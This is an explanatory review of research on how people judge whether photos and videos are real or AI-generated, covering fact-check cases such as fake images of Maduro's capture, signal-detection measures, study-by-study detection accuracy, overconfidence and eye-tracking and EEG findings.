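# How people judge whether images and videos are real: quick impressions, prior beliefs, later explanations and the cost in accuracy

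## What it means to judge whether an image or video is real

A veracity judgement is a viewer's decision about whether to accept an image or video as a true record of what it seems to show. People make these judgements whenever they see a news photograph, a clip in a social media feed or a picture forwarded by a friend, usually without noticing. For most of the history of photography, they could safely assume that a picture came from a camera, and their doubts were about staging, retouching and misleading captions. Now they may also doubt whether a camera was used at all, because generative AI can produce new images and video from a written description or existing images, and many of the results look like photographs even to careful viewers. A well-known example is the deepfake, an image or video in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they did not, or invents the person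 altogether.

Fact-checkers now routinely deal with content made or manipulated with AI. *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory's fact-checking network, counted 1,525 fact-checks in September 2026, of which 235 (15%) dealt with such content.

### Three questions inside "is it real?"

In ordinary speech, asking whether an image or video is real combines three questions, which can have different answers. The origin question is whether a camera recorded the content or AI generated it. The alteration question is whether a person or software changed what the camera recorded. The claim question is whether what people say about the picture is true, including the caption and the stated date and place.

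A genuine photograph can mislead when its caption is false, and examining the hands and shadows in the picture won't reveal the problem. After US forces seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, pictures that supposedly showed his arrest spread on social media. According to Misbar's *Fake and Misleading Images Claim to Show Venezuelan President Maduro's Capture* (2026), one of them was an old photograph of a different event. The British fact-checkers Full Fact dealt with a similar case that week, a video from 2024 that people shared with claims about the new strikes.

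The same event also produced an AI illustration of something that really happened. A widely shared picture showed Maduro being led from a plane by people in military fatigues. Full Fact found that some versions carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI products embed in their output. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a check by the European Broadcasting Union, found the watermark in every picture of a similar slideshow. People who believed these pictures were deceived about the details of the arrest, but not about whether it happened. Genuine footage of his arrival showed him at night among people in black jackets, and the photograph that Donald Trump later published showed him in a grey tracksuit. The claim therefore has to be specified before anyone can judge whether it is true, since US forces did capture Maduro but the scene didn't look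 like this.

People can establish that an image is AI-made without knowing whether the event it shows took place. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) identified a picture of a couple in their underwear near masked rioters as AI-made, but the robbery it illustrated remained unconfirmed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real or Fake*, note that an enhancement model can restyle a portrait and remove the traces of the camera sensor while the picture still depicts the same person. They object to labeling all such pictures "fake" because the label confuses a file's processing history with its factual accuracy. They sort pictures into four groups: camera-captured, retouched, tampered with (somebody has added, removed or replaced part of the scene) and fully synthetic. Whether an edit is acceptable still depends on the claim the picture is used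 to support, since a smoothed portrait is decent evidence of who attended a dinner but poor evidence of how tired they looked.

Knowing that a camera took a photo and that nobody edited it afterwards no longer guarantees that its details are accurate. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) describes phones whose built-in software invents detail at the moment of capture, mainly in digital zoom and night photography. In one example, the software turned the letters R and M on a licence plate into A and N. In another, it changed a person's gaze and the shape of their mouth and teeth. Masud and colleagues say most such additions are harmless sharpening.

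Technical tools can answer only some of these questions. Google says that its watermark cannot show whether AI generated a whole picture or modified an existing one. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's history. C2PA (2025), the industry standards body behind them, states that they do not indicate whether the recorded history is "true". *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that they also cannot show that the depicted event took place.

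In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 150,000 cases from X in which users had attached a corrective note to a misleading post with an image or video. Among the images, 60.2% were authentic pictures in a misleading context, 23.3% were edited and 16.3% were AI-generated. Among the videos, the corresponding shares were 75.6%, 9.3% and 12.8%. Software sorted the cases, and its labels matched a hand check of 600 of them 87% to 95% of the time. The AI-generated share was rising over the period covered, 2021 to January 2026, so these averages understate its recent level. Even so, a viewer who could recognise every AI-generated image would have caught only about one in six of the misleading images in the collection.

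Most experiments test only judgements of origin, meaning whether a camera recorded the content or AI generated it. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants labelled each of 20 images "real photo" or AI-generated. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), researchers told participants at the outset that "real" meant shot by a human and "fake" meant AI-generated. Origin is easier to test because researchers know the right answer for every item, whereas they would have to check claims case by case. But participants who have just heard that some items are AI-generated are more alert to fakes than people scrolling past a cat video usually are.

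### Cues, heuristics and prior beliefs

A cue is any feature of the picture, its content or its source that a viewer treats as evidence. An artifact is a visible flaw left by the generating model, such as a malformed hand or an object that could not work. Some artifacts are not cues, such as a sixth finger that nobody notices. A cue can also be something other than an artifact, as when very smooth skin leads viewers to doubt a genuine photograph. The forensic researcher Siwei Lyu pointed Full Fact to odd reflections and textures in the fake Maduro picture, which were artifacts that also served as cues.

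A heuristic is a mental shortcut for judging something from one or a few easily noticed cues. Heuristics save effort and often work, but they fail systematically when the cue is a poor guide to the truth. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), for example, readers of personal profiles took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although a language model easily produces both. With pictures, one possible shortcut is the realism heuristic, which Caci, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *The public mental representations of deepfake technology*, connect with the sense that images and sound resemble the world more closely than text does.

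Viewers' comments show which cues they say they use. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) covers 10,745 comments from a Reddit forum where people debate whether posted items are AI-made. Of all comments, 53.1% concluded "AI". The share was 65.9% among comments that mentioned visual artifacts and 37.8% among those that invoked knowledge of how AI systems fail. Commenters may have reached their verdicts for reasons other than the ones they gave.

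A prior belief is what the viewer thought likely before looking, either about the event shown or about how common fakes are. Somebody who had already heard of Maduro's capture had good reason to expect pictures of it, and the AI-made ones matched that expectation. Somebody convinced that half the internet is synthetic might have rejected a genuine photograph of the same scene. Caci and colleagues place this within schema theory, the view in psychology that people take in new information through knowledge structures they already hold. Relying on priors is reasonable, because a viewer without any would have to treat a snapshot of a dragon as no less plausible than one of a dog.

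### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often describe judgement as a mixture of fast thinking, which is effortless and hard to switch off, and slow thinking, which is deliberate and takes concentration. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the names System 1 and System 2 for them. On the usual account, fast thinking produces an answer, which slow thinking may check and correct but more often leaves unchanged. A viewer uses fast thinking to see at a glance that an image looks like a holiday photo, and slow thinking to ask whether the shadows are consistent or who posted it first.

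Researchers dispute whether these are really two systems. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defend a division into two types of process, based on whether a process draws on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. They think differences in speed only tend to accompany this division. David Melnikoff and John Bargh reply in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the supposed marks of each type, such as being unconscious, unintentional and efficient, do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had already argued in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011) that the same rules can underlie both quick and careful judgements.

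The dispute matters for whether a second look at a picture helps. If a separate slow process can overrule the first impression, a second look should help even when the viewer sees nothing new. If a single process gathers evidence until the viewer stops, extra time helps only while the picture contains evidence the viewer hasn't yet used, and a flawless fake contains very little. "Fast" and "slow" are still useful descriptions of how long and how hard somebody thinks, whichever side is right.

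### Measuring the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a participant classifies correctly, but it can be very misleading. In the digital literacy experiment, each participant saw 10 deepfakes and 5 real images, so someone who answered "fake" every time would have scored 67%.

Researchers therefore split the score in two. With AI-generated items as the signal, meaning the thing to detect, the hit rate is the share of AI-generated items that the viewer calls AI-generated. The false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the viewer wrongly calls AI-generated. Signal detection theory, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets it out, treats each item as giving the viewer some amount of evidence. AI-generated items give more evidence of being AI-generated on average, but the two spreads overlap, and the viewer has to pick a threshold above which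 to say "AI-generated". Two numbers then describe the viewer:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z is negative for proportions below one half. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two spreads. It measures how well the viewer separates AI-generated from real items, whichever answer the viewer favours. The criterion, c, measures response bias, which is the viewer's tendency to favour one answer whatever is on the screen. A positive c means the viewer favours "real", and a negative c means the viewer favours "AI-generated".

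Suppose two viewers each judge 100 AI-generated and 100 real items.

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated items flagged as AI | 70 | 40 |
| Real items flagged as AI | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | (70 + 60) / 200 = 65% | (40 + 90) / 200 = 65% |
| d′ | 0.52 − (−0.25) = 0.78 | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 |
| c | −½(0.52 − 0.25) = −0.14 | −½(−0.25 − 1.28) = 0.77 |

(The table shows z-values to two decimals, but the results were calculated from unrounded values.) Viewer B is the better judge of the evidence but loses accuracy by saying "real" too readily. If neither viewer were biased, B would reach about 70% accuracy with the same sensitivity, while A would stay at 65%. B's caution can still help when fakes are rare. In a feed where 10 items in 100 are AI-generated, A would flag 43 items and be right about 7 of them, while B would flag 13 and be right about 4. Which viewer does better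 depends on how harmful a missed fake is compared with a false accusation.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans 18 short silent videos each and found modest sensitivity (mean d′ = 0.66) and almost no bias (c = 0.024). Sensitivity can also fall below zero. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants had a d′ near −0.5. They flagged only about 30% of the AI-generated faces as synthetic, and they flagged real faces more often than that.

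Comparing such figures takes care. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* treats human voices as the signal, which reverses the sign of c, so a positive value there means a leaning towards "AI-generated". The simple formulas also assume that the two spreads are bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for a mixed set of faces, landscapes and cats. And d′ depends on the set of items as well as the viewer. Xue and colleagues screened their AI videos for visual realism, and a set full of obvious failures would have given a higher d′.

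### The argument in four claims

With these terms in place, it is possible to state precisely a common explanation of why people fall for AI-generated pictures:

1. Viewers form their verdicts within seconds.
2. When the picture does not settle the matter, prior beliefs do.
3. The reasons viewers state often come later. This is retrospective rationalisation: giving reasons for a verdict that the viewer put together after it and that did not produce it.
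4. Speed costs accuracy.

Conclusion: fakes that look ordinary and fit what viewers expect tend to pass.

The conclusion rests mainly on the second claim, and in signal-detection terms it combines two effects, since an ordinary look lowers sensitivity and a good fit with expectations moves the criterion towards "real". Experimenters can test the fourth claim directly by varying how long participants see each item. If people with a minute to look did no better than people with one second, haste would not be the cause, and the fakes would pass because the pictures contain too little evidence, however long people look. The conclusion would still hold if the third claim were false, but the value of asking people how they spot fakes would change, because advice based on their answers is only as good as the link between the reasons they give and the verdicts they reach.

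## How accurate people are, and how sure they feel

American adults recognise images from recent AI generators only a little more often than by guessing. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Das reports a rate of 54% for models released since 2025. The rate was about 71% for early versions of Midjourney, one of the first widely used image generators.

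A viewer who flags 54% of AI-generated images is guessing only if they also flag about 54% of real photographs, and in most studies people flag fewer than that. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured both rates. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators each produced a counterpart from the description. Each of 136 adults without forensic training then judged 10 real and 10 AI-generated pictures.

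The participants flagged 48.5% of the pictures from the hardest generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, a result that Tan and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance. But participants flagged only 35.8% of the real photographs, so they were still more suspicious of the fakes. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.33. A viewer with that sensitivity and no bias would classify about 56% of items correctly, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

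### Why scores differ between studies

Overall accuracy in published experiments ranges from about 50% to about 75%. At the top end, 50,444 participants in an experiment cited in *What you see is not what you get anymore* correctly identified 76% of synthetic and 74% of authentic photographs. The two best-known large studies found lower accuracy.

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz, in which players judge 15 pictures one at a time. In the first eight days of August 2024, about 12,500 people made roughly 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. About two thirds of the pictures they saw were AI-generated, so they would have scored higher by answering "AI" every time.

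Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, asked 1,276 people to judge whether items laid out like a social media feed were real, without telling them how many were synthetic. Participants were right about 49.4% of images, 50.7% of silent videos and 54.5% of videos with sound. Overall accuracy, including audio clips, was 51.2%.

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 2,203 American undergraduates on portraits of faces and 1,901 on ten-second videos of a person talking. The table compares these studies with the web test in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* and the experiment by Xue and colleagues on silent video clips. The last column gives d′, calculated from each study's group percentages, except for Xue and colleagues' figure, which is their own average over participants.

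| Study | Items | AI-generated items right | Real items right | Overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Images, video and audio, synthetic items from before 2023 | 38.8% | 64.6% | 51.2% | 0.09 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, faces | Faces from an older face generator | 31% | 67% | 49% | −0.06 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | Mostly face swaps in filmed clips | 50% | 75% | 63% | 0.67 |
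| Roca and colleagues | Images from several 2024 generators | 63% | about 60% | 62% | about 0.6 |
| *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | Hand-picked Midjourney pictures of people | 51.8% | 55.8% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| Tan and colleagues | Everyday evidence photographs, six generators | 65.4% | 64.2% | 64.8% | 0.76 |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent videos of everyday scenes | 61.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 0.66 |

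The choice of generator explains a large part of the spread. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, participants flagged 93.0% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83.1% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0. For the other four generators, the rates were between 48.5% and 62.4%. Without the top two, detection would have averaged about 54% instead of 65%, with the same viewers and the same kinds of scene. An overall detection rate for "AI images" therefore depends partly on which generators the researchers picked.

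Accuracy varies similarly for video. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. They recognised 79% of the AI clips made by animating a still picture, 49% of those made by extending a scene beyond its original frame, and 43% of those generated from a written description. The study used six clips per method and three different video tools, so the differences may come as much from the tools and the particular clips as from the methods.

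Accuracy also depends on how researchers choose among a generator's outputs. For the web test in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, the researcher ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result, arguing that people who post AI pictures do the same. Roca and colleagues wanted to represent the average output of 2024 and deliberately mixed easy and hard images. Their 62% and the web test's 54% can both be right, since the 62% applies to ordinary AI pictures and the 54% to the most realistic ones.

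Accuracy scores also depend on which real photographs researchers choose, since a strange one lowers the score just as a good fake does. Only three of the more than 1,000 images in the Microsoft quiz had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real. The hardest, which 12.6% of players got right, shows US troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, beside a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of a fast shutter speed.

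Tests with paired pictures produce higher scores than tests with single ones, even when viewers are no more perceptive. With a real and an AI-generated picture side by side, viewers need only decide which of the two looks more artificial, so they don't need a threshold and response bias largely drops out. If Φ is the function that turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion (it undoes z), the expected accuracy is:

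single items, no bias: Φ(d′/2)

pairs: Φ(d′/√2)

A d′ of 0.66 gives 63% accuracy with single items and 68% with pairs. Joe Youngblood showed 4,016 US consumers pairs of pictures, and they picked out the AI-generated one 71.6% of the time, according to DIYPhotography's *Most Americans Aren't Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows*. By the formulas above, that corresponds to roughly 66% with single items, close to what Tan and colleagues found. His own write-up, *Study: American Consumers Are Not Fooled by AI Generated Images*, includes one pair of Eiffel Tower pictures on which only 18% chose correctly. Guessing would have produced 50%, so most participants saw a difference between the two pictures but took the real one for the fake.

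It is less clear how much the choice of participants matters. The Microsoft players were volunteers, and Roca and colleagues counted only completed games. The web test circulated mainly through its author's personal and professional networks, and he suspects that this raised the score by bringing in people familiar with AI. In Cooke and colleagues' study, however, people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media got 51.9% right, only slightly more than the 51.1% for those unfamiliar with it. Age made more difference, with older participants doing worse, especially when the items had sound.

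Cooke and colleagues attribute their participants' low scores to the setting. In the published version, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, they argue that many experiments are unlike ordinary browsing because participants get paired choices, unlimited time or advance notice of how many items are fake. One experiment summarised in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* is consistent with this explanation. Participants answered questions about how likeable a video was before being asked whether the person in it was real, and they judged this correctly 51% of the time.

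The explanation is plausible, but Cooke and colleagues also used different items from the other studies, so their study cannot separate the two influences. Their cleanest comparison used thirty clips that appeared with sound in one survey and without it in another. Accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without.

The kinds of image people judge most accurately vary between studies. Players of the Microsoft quiz did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes, whereas Cooke and colleagues' participants did best on landscapes (54.7%) and worst on human faces (46.6%). The type of generator may explain the difference. Microsoft's players also misjudged faces from generative adversarial networks more than half the time. These networks are an older technique that is very good at faces and little else, and some of their faces look more real to viewers than photographs do.

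### Whether detection is getting harder

The studies differ so much in method that we can learn little from comparing them by date. The oldest fakes in the table were among the hardest to spot. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people mistook AI-generated images for real ones 44.2% of the time, so they caught about 56% of the fakes, and they recognised 66.9% of real photographs. Comparing that result with the 54% for recent models would suggest that almost nothing had changed in three years.

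The Epoch AI figures are better evidence of a trend because they compare generators within one set of measurements. They cover general-purpose generators that work from written descriptions. Roca and colleagues suggest that these generators had a recognisable look, over-refined and close to studio photography, which the public had learned to associate with AI. In their quiz, the AI pictures that fooled players most often looked realistic but not professional. They expected newer models to make their 62% figure out of date, and the rates for individual generators in the experiment by Tan and colleagues suggest this was true of the strongest ones.

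Results for video are harder to interpret. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report accuracies from 58% to 89% in earlier experiments, many of which used face swaps, where software replaces a face in filmed footage. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* reports that viewers in one of those experiments caught 71% of lower-quality deepfakes but only 24% of high-quality ones. Current tools generate the whole scene, so experiments from 2026 test a different skill.

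### Three kinds of overconfidence

Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, found that 57% were at least somewhat confident they could spot AI-generated content, including 16% who were very confident. In Conjointly's *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, the share who felt confident about images rose from 31% in June 2023 to 42% in October 2024, while the share who got at least 70% of the test images right fell. The share who felt confident was again 42% in September 2025, in Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*.

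Polls like these show that confidence is common, but to call it misplaced researchers have to compare each person's confidence with that person's results. Xue and colleagues did this for video, and they separated three errors that everyday talk of overconfidence runs together:

- Overestimation is believing that one's own score is higher than it is.
- Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher among other people than one does.
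- Overprecision is being too certain that a particular judgement is right.

They recruited US adults from an online panel in November 2025, with quotas for age, gender and race. Their AI clips came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and showed ordinary scenes related to health, the environment and entertainment. For each clip, they found real footage of the same topic. They kept 21 matched pairs after a pilot test with 100 people. Each participant saw nine AI-generated and nine human-made clips, never both versions of one topic. The clips looped until the participant answered.

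Before starting, participants estimated how many of the 18 clips they would judge correctly and how they would rank among 100 American adults. After each clip, they said whether it was AI-generated or human-made and how certain they were, from 0% to 100%. They also said how likely they would be to share it with family or friends.

On average, participants predicted their own scores almost exactly, expecting to get 61.9% right and getting 62.5%. Overplacement was substantial, with participants putting themselves at the 63rd percentile on average, 12.8 points above their actual position. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because participants compared themselves with American adults in general, while Xue and colleagues ranked them against one another. People who regularly take online studies may really be better at this task than the average American.

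Individual results varied widely around these averages. Xue and colleagues divided participants into four groups by score. The lowest group predicted they would get 59% right and got 45%, while the highest predicted 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues say this is consistent with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled people to overrate themselves most.

Luck could produce much of the same pattern. If every participant had had a 62.5% chance of judging each clip correctly, scores over 18 clips would still have varied with a standard deviation of about 11.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 13.7 points, so chance could account for about 70% of the variance between participants. The lowest group therefore probably contains many viewers of ordinary ability who were unlucky, and a forecast of 59% was sensible for them.

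Overprecision was also close to zero on average, with mean certainty at 63.7% and accuracy at 62.5%. This result depends on how participants read the scale. Someone guessing between two answers is right half the time and should report 50% certainty, but it would be natural to report 0%. If everyone had used 0% to mean a guess, 63.7% certainty would mean about an 82% chance of being right, and participants would have been overconfident by about 19 points.

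Tan and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by labelling their scale from 1 for "guessing" to 7 for "completely certain" and treating the two ends as 50% and 100%. The average rating of 5.18 therefore corresponds to 85% confidence, but participants were right 64.8% of the time. Accuracy was nearly the same in the two experiments, but participants showed almost no overconfidence in the other experiment and about 20 percentage points in this one. The wording of the scales could account for the whole difference in overconfidence.

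Even when viewers are overconfident, their confidence can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In Tan and colleagues' study, confidence tracked accuracy fairly well, with accuracy rising from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7. Even so, people who said they were completely certain were wrong nearly one time in five. Other results are mixed. The literature review in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites several studies in which people confidently labelled deepfakes as real, and another that found a modest positive link between confidence and accuracy.

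Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report that students were more confident about real faces than about deepfakes, but they calculated confidence from the same ten-point rating that students used to judge whether a face was real. A student who was sure that a deepfake was real was scored as having very low confidence, so the confidence score mostly measures accuracy.

These findings bear on a well-known claim that Nils Köbis and two colleagues made in the title of a 2021 paper, *Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can*. Later researchers disagree about whether its participants detected deepfakes better than chance. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 58% and call it above chance, while *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* lists the paper among those that found detection no better than chance. It adds that the experiment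 used 11 videos from a set of 166, and that people do significantly better than chance on the full set.

Xue and colleagues' participants beat chance on clips from the leading video tools of late 2025, so "cannot detect" is too strong as a general statement about video. It is still a fair description of many viewers looking at images from the strongest generators.

The claim that people think they can tell real from fake needs more revision. When asked to predict how well they would do, people on average predicted a mediocre score and got one. Xue and colleagues also cite a study of AI-manipulated video in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% were underconfident. Many people do wrongly believe that others are worse at spotting fakes than they are. It is still unclear whether viewers are also too certain about individual pictures, because the answer depends on the scale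 used.

### Certainty, the leaning towards "real" and sharing

Overplacement was the largest of the three errors that Xue and colleagues measured, but overprecision was the one most consistently linked to how participants responded to the videos. People whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy were somewhat more inclined to call clips human-made (a higher criterion c in signal-detection terms), although the sample's average criterion was almost exactly neutral. Xue and colleagues suggest that both tendencies may come from failing to question a first impression. A viewer who thinks a clip looks like footage and doesn't consider how that could be wrong will answer "human-made" and feel sure of it. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it, because they did not vary how much participants scrutinized the clips.

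Willingness to share averaged 2.4 on a seven-point scale, and it was also about a third of a point higher among participants one standard deviation higher in overprecision. When Xue and colleagues analysed the three errors separately, each was positively linked with willingness to share. When they put all three into one model, along with background characteristics, only overprecision was still linked with it.

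Greater overconfidence went with more willingness to share clips that participants judged human-made, and with less willingness to share clips they judged AI-generated. This would make sense if people value AI videos less and act more readily on judgments they feel sure of.

These are all associations, and they could arise without certainty causing anyone to share. Participants gave their verdict, certainty and willingness to share one after another for each clip, so one answer may have influenced the next. Someone who habitually picks high numbers will look both certain and eager to share. A person can also score high on overprecision either by being very sure or by being often wrong. Asking about a clip's origin just before asking about sharing may have made origin matter more than it would in a real feed. The sharing question did not ask whether participants would present the clip as real,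 so some may have meant to pass on an obvious fake because it was funny.

Older participants, frequent users of generative AI and people who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident in all three senses, but for different reasons. Older participants scored lower but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower. Frequent users and those who felt AI-literate scored better than others but still overrated themselves. Xue and colleagues conclude that training for experienced users should address their confidence as well as their detection skill.

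## What people take in during the first seconds

People can recognise roughly what a picture shows, such as a beach, a street protest or a smiling face, in a fraction of a second. Psychologists call this impression the gist. It includes the kind of place, the layout and roughly what is going on, but not details such as the number of fingers on a hand. Someone who decides within a second or two that a picture is real has little besides the gist to go on.

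### What fits into a glance

Recordings of brain activity show how early the gist of a picture forms. In *Are you for real?*, Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022) showed 22 people rapid streams of faces, cars and bedrooms, with each picture on screen for 33 milliseconds, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). From about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a computer program could tell from the recordings which of the three kinds it was. The timing was similar for photographs and AI-generated pictures, so knowing what a picture shows gives no hint of where it came from.

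Detail takes longer, because the eye sees sharply only in a small area around the point it is looking at. To inspect the rest of a picture, people have to move their eyes from spot to spot, and each stop is called a fixation. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 21,379 fixations in 1,573 viewings of five-second clips, or just under three per second. At that rate, someone who sees a picture for one second can look closely at two or three places in it. According to an article in Stuff (2025), people who are scrolling take in the gist and can overlook small inconsistencies.

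People mostly perceive a face as a whole, from the arrangement of its parts, rather than checking each feature separately. Researchers test this by turning faces upside down, which disrupts whole-face perception but leaves every feature in place. The literature review in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment in which people became worse at detecting deepfakes when the face was upside down, misaligned or partly covered. This suggests that they relied on the whole face more than on small flaws. In *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), participants looked mainly at the nose, whatever kind of face they saw. Looking there suits taking in the whole face better than checking details such as earrings.

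Zhao and colleagues also asked 38 participants to judge whether 112 faces were real or fake, showing each face for between 17 milliseconds and one second. Even at 17 milliseconds, participants were right about more than 83% of the faces from Stable Diffusion, a generator that works from written descriptions. Nobody can inspect a face in that time, so they must have relied on the overall look of the picture. But they caught only about 20% of face swaps and about 7% of the faces from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network that produces portraits. With longer displays, accuracy improved on the face swaps but fell on the StyleGAN faces.

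An unusual subject can also draw the eye. In a task with pictures of cars and buildings (De Winter et al., 2025), participants looked first at the AI-generated pictures more often when the design was futuristic.

### Brain responses to fakes that viewers miss

Moshel and colleagues also compared the brain's responses to real and AI-generated faces, using StyleGAN faces of two qualities, which they called realistic and unrealistic. From about 100 milliseconds onwards, the program could tell the unrealistic fakes from real faces. For the realistic fakes, the difference emerged at about 170 milliseconds, peaked at about 200 and was gone soon after 240. At the peak, the program was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect was tiny but reliable across the group. It disappeared when the realistic faces were upside down, which links it to the perception of the face as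 a whole.

Separate groups of online participants saw each face for 200 milliseconds and said whether it was real or fake. They judged 63% of the realistic fakes to be fake, but also 69% of the real faces in the same test. Their sensitivity (d′) was −0.17, slightly below the chance level of 0. With the unrealistic fakes, d′ was 0.48.

In *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026) argue, roughly, that the brain detects fakes that the viewer misses. They analysed EEG recordings from 26 students who saw 220 real and 220 StyleGAN2 faces while watching for occasional bluish ones. A face-specific response that peaked at about 190 milliseconds was larger for real faces. Several later responses, between 250 and 450 milliseconds, were larger for AI-generated faces. When 25 other students classified the same faces, they correctly identified only 33% of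 the AI-generated ones and 62% of the real ones.

Brain activity can differ between two sets of pictures because of any average difference between them, so different responses to real and AI-generated faces don't necessarily show that the brain registers which are artificial. Another 25 students rated the AI-generated faces as more attractive than the real ones (3.12 against 2.31 on a five-point scale) and more familiar. Proverbio and Dosaikina themselves connect the later brain responses with attractiveness and familiarity.

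If the early signal influenced people's judgments, people should have been best at judging the faces that the program classified best. Moshel and colleagues found this link only for the unrealistic fakes. For the realistic ones, there is no good evidence that the brain correctly identifies them as fake and that viewers fail to use this information.

Both EEG studies compared one group's brain activity with another group's answers. *Neural Signatures of Real and AI-Generated Face Perception*, a conference abstract by Dixon, DiCostanzo and colleagues (2026), measured both in the same people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which locates brain activity well but is too slow to time it to the millisecond. Participants did no better than chance at telling real faces from AI-generated ones, yet their early visual areas responded more strongly to the real faces. In another scanning study,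 *When fakes feel real*, the anterior insula, which earlier research connects with uncertainty and signs of untrustworthiness, responded less to AI-generated faces and also less to faces that viewers perceived as real.

Not every experiment finds a mismatch between people's brain responses and their verdicts. In *Real and Deepfake Face Recognition*, another EEG study, participants classified about 76% of faces correctly. The studies by Moshel, Proverbio and Dixon all used faces from versions of StyleGAN, so their results may not apply to the general-purpose generators that people use now. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) uses portraits from diffusion models, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, but its main experiment included only the 82 faces that raters reliably saw as artificial, about a quarter of the pool.

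### Looking at a scene without seeing its flaws

People can miss something obvious in a scene because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the classic demonstration, many people counting the passes in a basketball video fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Viewers can easily miss flaws in AI-generated video in the same way, because they tend to follow the action and the flaw may be elsewhere in the frame.

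In one AI-generated clip studied by Shi and colleagues, a burning stick bursts a balloon, and the one stick becomes two during the clip. Viewers trying to understand the clip looked mostly at the bursting balloon and then at the remains on the table. Viewers trying to detect AI spread their gaze more widely and looked more at the area with the error.

In the experiment, 40 participants first watched 20 five-second clips and described each in a sentence. After a break, they watched 20 different clips and said whether each was AI-generated. Half the clips in each part were real footage of physical events, nature, food or sport, with no identifiable people. Google's Veo 3.1 generated the other half from descriptions and still frames of real clips.

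When participants were looking for signs of AI, they looked at each spot in the AI-generated clips for less time and made longer jumps between spots. Whether a clip was actually AI-generated made almost no difference to their gaze. The only significant difference was that their pupils were wider for AI-generated clips during the detection task, but Shi and colleagues did not control for brightness, which also affects pupil size. Participants' beliefs made more difference, as they made more fixations on AI-generated clips they thought were real than on those they identified as AI-generated.

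Shi and colleagues conclude that gaze depends more on whether viewers think a video is real than on whether it is. But gaze could also shape the belief, since a viewer who notices a flaw can stop searching, while one who doesn't will keep scanning until the clip ends and then answer "real". This fits another of their examples, in which a tennis ball slowly changes from green to brown while an orange ball rolls quickly past. The people who missed the fake had looked more at other parts of the scene. Because participants gave their verdict only at the end, the experiment cannot show whether the belief or the gaze pattern came first.

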